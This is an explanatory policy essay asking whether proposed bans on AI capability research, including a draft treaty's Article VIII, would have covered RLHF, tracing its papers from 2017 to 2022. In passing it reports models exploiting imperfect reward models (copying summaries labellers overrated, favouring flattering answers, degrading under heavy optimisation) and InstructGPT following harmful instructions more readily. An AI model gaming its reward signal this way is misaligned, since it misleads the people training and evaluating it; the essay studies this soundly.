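# Would a Ban on Capability Research Have Caught RLHF?

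## What RLHF is, and how research restrictions can be defined

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare pairs of outputs, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and further training steers the system towards outputs that this model scores highly. By 2023 RLHF had become the central method for fine-tuning the best language models, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

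RLHF grew partly out of worries about safety. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), mainly from the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted a way to give a machine a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. They linked that difficulty to the fear that AI systems will pursue objectives at odds with human values. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) credited the method with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs. Lambert (2025), a researcher who has trained many such models, writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF enabled ChatGPT's massive success.

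RLHF was meant to make AI do what people want, and it also made AI sell, partly because an assistant that does what its user asks is both easier to steer and more worth paying for. This makes RLHF an awkward case for anyone who wants to restrict capability research, meaning research that makes AI systems able to do more, or able to do the same with less computing power. A rule that stopped RLHF would have stopped work that its developers regarded as safety research, but exempting it might have let through one of the steps that turned language models into a mass product.

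### How RLHF works

The standard RLHF method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT model. OpenAI trained ChatGPT the same way, with small changes in how it collected the data.

RLHF begins with a pretrained language model, which has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Such a model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert gives the example of a large pretrained model that receives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly supplies George W. Bush, but then continues with text about the governor of Florida and an internet gambling law.

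Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model trains to imitate them. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for this and the later labelling, and about 13,000 training prompts for the fine-tuning. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that this kind of training does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as picking the wrong synonym. It also needs people who can produce the desired behaviour themselves.

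RLHF uses human comparisons because judging a behaviour is often easier than performing it. In the 2017 experiments, people watched two clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a video game and said which was better. For InstructGPT, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. These judgments are noisy, and Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

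From these pairs the developers train a reward model. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, altered so that it puts out a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The link between rewards and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ at

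$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the odds of a win. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people really made as probable as possible. That means minimising the loss, averaged over all the pairs,

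$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is now the answer the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected.

Lambert's (2026) lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* includes a prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer describes the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing, and the other describes people building a special rocket and coming home safely. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the reward model gives the formal answer 0.5 and the plain one 1.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person picks the plain answer is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. If the labeller picks it, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the labeller picks the formal answer, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other. The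 loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both would change nothing, and a reward doesn't measure how good an answer is in absolute terms.

In the last stage the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process would find answers that fool the reward model, which is after all only an imperfect guess at what people like. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

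$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the supervised model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the model from collapsing into a single way of answering, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

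In the moon example, let $\beta = 0.1$ and suppose training has made the plain answer four times as likely as it was at the start. The penalty is $0.1 \times \log 4 \approx 0.14$, which leaves $1.5 - 0.14 = 1.36$. Suppose training has also made a bizarre, flattering answer a million times likelier, and the reward model wrongly scores it at 2.5. Its penalty is about 1.38, which leaves 1.12. So the plain answer scores higher once the penalty for drift is subtracted, even though the flattering answer has the higher raw reward.

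The objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. In principle, then, RLHF reweights answers that the starting model could already have given. But a language model gives almost every string of words some tiny probability, so reweighting can bring out answers that no user would otherwise have seen.

The two formulas also contain no term for safety or capability. The labellers and their instructions determine which behaviour is rewarded. The same equations train a better programmer if labellers reward working code, and a more cautious assistant if they reward polite refusals. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

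RLHF is a form of preference learning, which is any training from judgments of which output is better, whether people or AI systems make them. Some later methods skip the separate reward model, and much of the feedback now comes from AI systems, as Lambert notes in the lecture. Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

### Why limits on computing power lead to limits on research

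Proposals to restrain AI tend to start with computing power, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count. They usually cap the number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set such a cap, between $10^{24}$ and $10^{27}$ operations.

A cap of this kind limits capability only while methods stay the same, because better algorithms let a fixed amount of computing power produce a more capable model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, collects estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even the low end is a problem. If a model needs $10^{25}$ operations today, the same capability would need a tenth of that in a little over two years at the threefold rate, or in less than seven months at the sixtyfold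 rate. Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps home computers.

For this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose restricting research, though they concede that doing so is normally a bad idea. Their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Barnett works at the same institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, but the arithmetic does not depend on that aim.

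Capping the number of chips researchers can use to test ideas probably wouldn't be enough on its own to restrict research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight high-end AI chips provide. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines what share of known innovations people could still have discovered under various caps, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. They would likely slow it somewhat, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, and finding out which ones takes a lot of chips.

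RLHF is on the algorithmic side of this divide because it changes what a model of a given size does. OpenAI's labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from its predecessor, GPT-3, which has 175 billion. It is harder to say whether people's preference for a model's answers is also evidence that the model is more capable, but anyone writing a rule about capability research has to decide.

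### Three ways to draw the line

Barnett and Scher both leave open exactly which research to restrict. A drafter could define it by what it does, what it consists of, or why people do it. The three sample rules below are versions of these approaches, kept simple enough to apply to the historical record.

An effect-based definition covers research according to what it does, or can be expected to do, to AI capabilities. The sample version loosely follows the article on research in the draft treaty:

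> Under an effect rule, the regulator restricts research that informed people can expect, from the evidence available at the time, to make general-purpose AI systems significantly more capable or to sharply cut the computing power needed to build them.

This directly targets what worries the regulator. But somebody must forecast the results of research before anyone has done it, and decide what "significantly" means.

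Forecasting is what a list-based definition tries to avoid. It covers research if the method, topic or product appears on a list drawn up beforehand, so that a researcher can check the list and know where they stand:

> List rule: the regulator restricts research whose method, topic or product appears on a list published before the research began.

Whether a list would restrict RLHF then depends on its entries. "Reinforcement learning", "training methods for language models" and "new model architectures" are all plausible entries, and their effects on RLHF would be quite different. A fair test can use only entries that a drafter had some reason to write at the time, which rules out putting "reward models trained on human comparisons" on a hypothetical list from 2016.

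The remaining approach asks about purpose. An intent-based definition covers or exempts research according to the aim for which people do it, and its obvious attraction is that it could leave safety work alone:

> Under an intent rule, the regulator restricts research on training general-purpose AI systems unless the research's main documented purpose is to make them safer or make them do what people intend.

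The word "documented" is included because regulators cannot observe researchers' intentions directly and have to rely on grant applications, research plans and the introductions of papers. Even when researchers are sincere, these documents may be incomplete, and once an exemption depends on them, people have a reason to write them differently.

Real proposals combine these forms. The draft treaty states a general test of effect, names particular categories of research, and exempts work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Considering the sample rules separately shows which element determines whether RLHF is covered.

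### The rules of the test

No regulator was applying any of these rules while researchers developed RLHF, so this test applies them hypothetically to the historical record. It uses three decision dates, each the month of an important paper. In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues described the method for simulated robots and video games. In September 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used it to train language models to summarise text. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, Ouyang and colleagues extended it to instructions of almost any kind.

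At each date, the imagined regulator may use only the paper published that month and anything earlier. The experiments in that paper are already over, so the decision concerns the work that would come next. In June 2017, for instance, the regulator has to decide whether the rule covers further research on learning from human comparisons, knowing about robots and Atari games but not about chatbots. At all three dates, the regulator may not consider the success of ChatGPT or later judgments about what made it succeed, including Lambert's. The wording of the rules stays fixed, though the regulator may update the list between dates as the field changes.

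Whether a rule would have covered RLHF is a separate question from whether it should have. The first depends on the rule's text and the evidence available at the time. A rule that covers RLHF can be wrong to do so if the research did more good than harm or if others would have done it anyway, and a rule that misses RLHF is not necessarily worse for it. "Should have" can mean either that covering RLHF was a sensible decision given what people knew, or that it would have turned out well. Events after November 2022 are relevant only to the second meaning, which depends on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened had nobody done the research.

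A rule can also cover research without banning it. The draft treaty has two classes of restricted research. Governments monitor controlled research and make it available for international review, and they prohibit banned research. Scher uses "restricted research" only for the prohibited class, but the test uses the broader sense, in which a rule covers RLHF if it places the work under any official control. The measures Scher lists for controlled research include registering plans in advance and submitting results for review before publication. Under such measures, the team behind the 2017 paper could have gone on to language models after filing a research plan, whereas a ban would have forced them to stop.

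## What was known about RLHF before ChatGPT

Researchers had been training machines on human rankings for years by June 2017. Christiano and colleagues, who published a paper on the method that month, cite work going back to 2011 and describe their algorithm as following the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. The systems in those two papers dealt with small problems and relied on hand-designed features. The 2017 paper showed that the approach also worked with deep learning, on much harder tasks and for very little money.

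### Robots and Atari games, 2017

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid each task's built-in score from the system, so it had to work out its goal from people's choices between pairs of clips. They could then grade the system by the hidden score and compare it with an ordinary reinforcement learning system that had seen the score during training.

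Most of the people were contractors who had read a sentence or two about the task. They took three to five seconds over a typical comparison. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match the ordinary system. Atari was harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. The system learned a good deal on most of the games, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because one- or two-second clips of that game are confusing to watch. On the driving game Enduro, it beat the ordinary system it was compared with. That system rarely passed another car by luck and so had little to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress towards passing one.

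The more striking results came from behaviours for which no score exists. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot called Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and go again. (The researchers gave the feedback themselves this time.)

In the main experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the system did during training, and the costs were small. By the paper's estimate, one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labelling at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already comparable, the researchers saw diminishing returns in reducing feedback further.

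An early problem also appeared when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the goal. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on and on. The reward model had been trained only on a beginner's clumsy play, and it became unreliable once the play improved.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that handling goals which are hard to specify, such as having a robot clean a table or scramble an egg, "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly". They called the work a step towards practical applications. A regulator reading this in June 2017 would have seen an explicit claim that the method could widen what AI can do, but the only evidence came from games and simulations, and none of the experiments involved text.

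### Language models, 2019 and 2020

The first results with a large language model were mixed. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied RLHF to GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters. They first trained it to write in a particular style. Labellers read a passage from a book and four continuations, then picked the most cheerful one or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive. With about 5,000 choices per task, RLHF produced models whose text labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

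Summarization went less well, because the model mostly copied. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. After 60,000 choices, labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But on both kinds of text, they preferred a trivial program that copies the first three sentences to the RLHF model.

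The paper calls these models "smart copiers" and offers two explanations. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions penalised mistakes but not copying. The labellers may also have been checking mainly for copied text, because that is quick to do. Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate. The researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. Still, the 96% win rate reflected how labellers worked more than how well the model could summarise, which is a problem for using human preference as a measure of capability.

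A bug suggested that RLHF could train a model towards the worst behaviour as efficiently as towards the best. A code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward and of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Because the labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write only that, in fluent English, whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished.

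Ziegler and colleagues thought their work "important both from a capability and safety perspective". For capability, they singled out dialogue, where it is hard to define success without the human participant and where models that have only learned to imitate tend to do badly in long exchanges. They therefore connected RLHF with conversation in print three years before ChatGPT, but they reported no experiment on it. They also released code and a small version of the model, and noted that another group had trained a summariser on human evaluations at the same time.

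A year later the copying problem was largely gone. Stiennon and colleagues used bigger models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and took far more care over labelling. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of live during training, gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and kept checking whether the labellers' choices agreed with their own. The dataset grew to almost 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

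People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only had supervised fine-tuning. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how the two models would have compared directly. The odds of beating the human summaries were $0.61/0.39 \approx 1.56$ for the small model and $0.43/0.57 \approx 0.75$ for the large one. The ratio of these odds is about 2.1, so the small model should win about two direct comparisons out of three. It also needs roughly a tenth of the computing power per word, so a company selling summaries would have noticed the advantage.

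The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their advantage over supervised fine-tuning at 6.7 billion parameters. After adjusting for length, people still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. The bigger gap in the evidence is that the labelling took thousands of hours, and the team lacked the resources to put the same effort into high-quality example summaries for the supervised models. So the experiment doesn't settle how much of the gain came from RLHF and how much from better human data.

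The models were trained only on Reddit posts, but they summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news. This was evidence that the method taught something more general than one format. However, as the researchers optimised more strongly against an early reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

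The method was no longer cheap enough for a hobbyist, but a company could easily afford it. The reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, the amount of work 320 AI training chips can do in a day. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the methods could apply to "any task where humans can compare samples", and listed dialogue as their first example.

### Following instructions, 2022

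Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts for InstructGPT from customers trying earlier versions of the model through OpenAI's paid service. Nearly half of these prompts asked for a piece of writing, and about 8% were chat.

The result that a small InstructGPT model could beat the original GPT-3 came from labellers' choices on prompts of this kind. The gap was wider at equal size. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. Some of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, which alone beat a well-prompted GPT-3. But the full method won about 73% of comparisons with the supervised version, so reinforcement learning also made a real difference.

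The model was also more reliable in ways customers would care about. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It could follow some instructions in French and answer questions about code, although such prompts were very rare in its training data.

All this took little computing power. The paper measures it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day, or about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations.

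| Training run | Petaflop/s-days | Operations | Share of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, original training | 3,640 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 175 billion parameters | 4.9 | $4.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.13% |
| RLHF, 175 billion parameters | 60 | $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ | 1.6% |

The figures leave out the labelling and the experiments along the way, but even with those included, the total was a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3, according to the paper. None of these runs would have come near $10^{24}$ operations, the lowest cap in the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares.

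Ouyang and colleagues wrote that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in aligning existing models was at that point "more cost-effective than training larger models". They also reported that customers were already using aligned models in production.

On standard tests, the plain version of RLHF made GPT-3 worse. Scores fell on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and on translation from French. The paper calls such losses an "alignment tax". The researchers reduced them by mixing some of the original next-word training into the reinforcement learning. The HellaSwag score then rose above GPT-3's, but reading comprehension and translation scores stayed below. So in March 2022 the record contained a large gain by one measure and small losses by another. Whether a regulator thought RLHF made the model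 more capable, or only more pleasant to use, would have depended on which measure counted as capability.

The deciding evidence came a month later, in April 2022, from the AI company Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on two sets of comparisons. For the first set, workers asked a model for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful reply. For the second, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one. The researchers then gave the models seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and language.

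The effect of RLHF on the scores depended on model size. Below about 10 billion parameters, RLHF lowered them. At 13 and 52 billion, it raised them when the prompt had no worked examples and left them about the same when it included a few. One way to read this is that the larger models already had the knowledge, and RLHF helped them use it without examples. The paper notes that the size comparison may be confounded, because the workers had mostly been talking to 52-billion-parameter models and their feedback may have suited large models best.

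RLHF also improved the programming scores of large models that had already been trained on code, even though the feedback contained hardly any code. The gains were modest, and prompting the original model with a couple of code examples worked slightly better.

Bai and colleagues asked whether alignment training reduces capability and answered, for large models, "an almost-categorical no". They went further in the discussion, writing, "Behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability", which is awkward for any rule that needs alignment and capability to be separable. The paper appeared seven months before ChatGPT but a month after the last decision date, so the imagined regulator of March 2022 cannot use it. A decision in May would have rested on noticeably stronger evidence that RLHF can raise test scores as well as satisfy users.

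### Who warned about commercial use?

The papers contain many warnings, most of them about misuse. Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that someone could use human feedback to make a model more persuasive, to make people dependent on it, or to produce abuse aimed at particular individuals. They also expected that many jobs would become more likely to be automated as models got better at tasks that only humans could do before.

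By March 2022, measurements supported these worries. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for toxic text. It followed both instructions more closely, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that models that are better at following users' intentions are also easier to misuse, for instance to write convincing misinformation.

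The clearest dated remark about commerce is in the Anthropic paper, where Bai and colleagues thought that even straightforward commercial uses "seem worrisome", especially if companies also trained models for user engagement and persuasion. Elsewhere in the paper, they expected aligned models to be "more user-friendly and deployable" than raw ones, and saw little reason to release a model without alignment training.

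These remarks come close to predicting what happened, but they are about companies training models towards bad goals. None of the five papers warns that RLHF would make language models easier to sell, and that the resulting money and competition would speed up AI development as a whole. If anything, the developers treated commercial appeal as good news. Ouyang and colleagues feared that companies would not adopt a safety method that made their models worse, so they wanted a method with a low alignment tax.

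Some people in AI safety recall that they argued before ChatGPT that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use, and that colleagues who worked on the method expected a much smaller effect. They may well remember correctly, but they wrote this down after ChatGPT's success, when it was easy to see which arguments had mattered, and a regulator in 2022 couldn't have consulted their accounts. By March 2022, though, the regulator did have the information needed to make the same argument: the method was cheap, customers were already using the results, and a developer had stated that the method was a better investment than a bigger model.

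The table lists what had been published by each decision date. It includes the 2019 results under September 2020 and leaves out the Anthropic paper, which was published too late.

| Decision date | Latest paper | Strongest result | Known weaknesses | What the developers had written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Near-match with ordinary training on robot tasks after 700 comparisons; backflip after 900 | Mixed results on Atari; Pong agent that never scores; no experiments with text | Could widen the reach of machine learning |
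| September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model beat those of a supervised model ten times larger | Copying in 2019; worse summaries under heavy optimisation; no equally costly supervised comparison | Suits any task where people can compare outputs, including dialogue; risks of manipulation, abuse and job loss |
| March 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers prefer a 1.3-billion-parameter model to GPT-3 with 175 billion; RLHF at full size takes 1.6% of GPT-3's training compute | Lower scores on reading comprehension and translation; follows harmful instructions | Better value than larger models for customers' tasks; already in production; easier to misuse |

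## Definitions by effect

The case for defining restricted research by its effects is that what developers call a method doesn't change how much it adds to a model's abilities. Ouyang and colleagues presented RLHF as a way to align language models with their users, but also reported that, for OpenAI's customers, it was more cost-effective than training a larger model. A regulator worried about what AI systems will be able to do should care more about that comparison than about the method's stated purpose.

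Sorting research by subject can miss important work too. In June 2017, the same month as Christiano and colleagues' paper, a team at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly every large language model since, in a paper about machine translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A rule based on effect at least addresses the gains in capability that a ban is meant to prevent, and it covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. Scher and colleagues want that breadth because an approach other than deep learning might need far less computing power and so escape any limit on chips.

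### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII of the draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 is the fullest attempt to define restricted research by its effect. It restricts only research that "would materially advance toward ASI" or would make the treaty harder to verify. The draft describes ASI (artificial superintelligence) as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

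The article lists four categories of restricted research. Two cover the manufacture and design of AI chips, and a third covers training methods that spread the work over many sites or evade the treaty's computing limits. RLHF could fall only under the remaining category, which covers improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI systems. An improvement counts if it would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or dramatically reduce the computing power needed.

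The draft exempts and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and "robotics for specific tasks". But the exemption applies only if the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities, so researchers can't make a general method exempt by testing it on a narrow problem.

The article does not mention RLHF, but according to its notes, a ban would have to include advances in algorithms for post-training, pretraining and running finished models. Elsewhere, the draft names innovations that make much better use of fine-tuning as a major risk, partly because they might come with little warning. The notes are also broader than the article, which restricts research that *would* raise capabilities *significantly*. The notes refer to all research that *might* raise them, and the difference between "would" and "might" matters a great deal for RLHF.

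The treaty's computing limits would not have caught RLHF. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, monitoring begins at $10^{22}$ operations, and post-training above $10^{23}$ is prohibited. RLHF on the largest InstructGPT model took about $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, roughly half the monitoring threshold. Whether the treaty covers RLHF therefore depends on Article VIII.

An effect rule of this kind restricts research when

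$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,M(\text{with the research}) - M(\text{without it}) \;\big|\; \text{evidence at the time}\,\big] > \tau.$$

$M$ is some measure of AI capability, $\tau$ is the threshold for a significant gain, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. The draft leaves the choice of $M$ and $\tau$ to an international Research Controls division, which would answer researchers' questions about the boundary and adjust it as the field changed.

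### Applying the article to RLHF

In June 2017, RLHF probably did not meet the threshold of raising capabilities significantly. On most tasks, the system that learned from people did about as well as, or worse than, an ordinary system that could see the score. This was impressive for a method that never sees the score, but it was not a gain in performance. The advance was in tasks without a score, such as a simulated robot's backflip, and research on simulated robots is close to the draft's example of permitted research. There were also hardly any general-purpose AI systems for the method to improve. However, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" suggested that learning from people could let machine learning be applied more widely. This is a reason to think RLHF might raise capabilities significantly, but it is not enough to conclude that it would.

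General-purpose models existed by September 2020, since OpenAI had described GPT-3 that May. Stiennon and colleagues had worked on one application, summarising text, and a regulator who looked only at the finished experiments would have exempted them. But the regulator would have to decide on the team's next project. The exemption would probably have covered a proposal to train a better summariser, but probably not a proposal to use the same method on any task where people can compare outputs, which is how the team described the method's scope.

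It is harder to judge whether the wider project then counts as significant. A small RLHF model had beaten a supervised model ten times its size, a bigger saving than the one attributed to the transformer. But the saving was for a single task, and some of it may have come from better human data. I would not expect two careful regulators to agree, and much would depend on how the researchers filled in the form.

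On its most natural reading, the article would have covered RLHF in March 2022. The method worked on instructions of almost any kind, labellers preferred the results by a large margin, and it cost little. That reading holds even though an assistant at the level of GPT-3 was nowhere near superintelligence, because "toward" describes a direction. If the clause applied only to systems already close to superintelligence, it would leave out most of the gradual progress that the treaty is meant to stop.

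By then the method was public, in papers from 2017 onwards and in the code that Ziegler and colleagues had released. The draft would forbid people to publish or teach banned research, and it asks governments to set up secure channels for reporting discoveries that unexpectedly qualify. Those provisions might have kept the InstructGPT paper's results private if the regulator had seen them first, but they could not have made the method secret again. A restriction in March 2022 could still have delayed the next steps, such as collecting conversations to train a chatbot, at companies that obeyed it.

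### InstructGPT on four measures

The March 2022 verdict assumes that labellers' preferences are a fair measure of capability. Other measures give different answers for the same model.

Consider what human preference implies if a regulator takes it at face value. GPT-3 has about 135 times as many parameters as the small InstructGPT model that labellers preferred to it. OpenAI had trained its GPT-3 models of different sizes on the same amount of text, so the larger one also took roughly 135 times the computing power. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a 135-fold saving equals

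$$\frac{\ln 135}{\ln 3} \approx 4.5 \text{ years}$$

of progress from one paper. The same sum gives 1.8 years for the transformer. It is hard to believe that RLHF was more than twice as big an advance as the transformer, and a small InstructGPT model certainly did not know as much as GPT-3. Labellers were rewarding it for doing what they asked. The "smart copiers" of 2019 had already shown that people can prefer a model for reasons that have little to do with its abilities.

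A regulator relying on public benchmarks, however, would have concluded that RLHF made the model slightly less capable, because several of the scores that plain RLHF had lowered stayed below GPT-3's even after the researchers' fix.

Text-prediction loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, is even less favourable to the idea that RLHF is capability research. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that when a question appears on the web, another question follows 60% of the time, as in a quiz, and an answer follows 40% of the time. A well-trained base model learns those proportions, and its average loss is

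$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.67.$$

RLHF then teaches it to answer 90% of the time. Users are happier, but on the same web text the loss is now

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.1 + 0.4 \ln 0.9) \approx 1.42.$$

By this measure the model has become much worse. It no longer imitates the web, because its users did not want it to.

Revenue comes closest to measuring what eventually made RLHF important, but it is the hardest measure to use in advance. In March 2022, the regulator would have had the developers' statement about value for money, but no published sales figures that isolated the effect of RLHF. Revenue also rises when a company cuts its prices or improves its website, neither of which is capability research.

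| Measure | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3, on the evidence of March 2022 | Covered by an effect rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | Preferred 85% of the time at equal size | Yes |
| Public benchmarks | Lower on reading comprehension and translation; higher on HellaSwag after mixing in original training | No |
| Text-prediction loss | No improvement, and probably worse | No |
| Revenue | Customers already using it; no separate sales figures | Unclear |

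A regulator that used several measures would need a rule for combining them. RLHF is covered if a significant gain on any one measure is enough, but not if every measure has to improve. I think the most sensible starting point is success on the tasks people bring to a model, because it counts following instructions as an ability without treating every pleasant answer as one. The drop in made-up information, for instance, is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

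### Limits based on text prediction

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using text prediction to limit AI development. He argues that most modern AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. He therefore wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations.

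*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the central passage of OpenAI's proposal. Developers would agree on a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, a perplexity of roughly 2 on OpenAI's test data. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

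These limits apply to models, while Article VIII limits research, but the choice of measure matters in the same way. OpenAI's published figures are for base models, before any RLHF, so by that measure RLHF has no effect.

RLHF's effect on capability should count as more than zero even if it adds nothing to the base model, because users, companies and criminals are affected by what they can get out of a model in practice. An ability that nobody can reach does little good or harm. There is still a respectable argument for counting the effect as zero. In theory, RLHF reweights answers that the base model could already give, so it only makes an existing ability easier to use. It is also so cheap that, once a capable base model exists, somebody will probably bring the ability out. On this view, a regulator should concentrate on the expensive stage that creates the ability.

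Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published the losses of Anthropic's models, but pointed out that the measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and be helpful assistants. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports the figures he used in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

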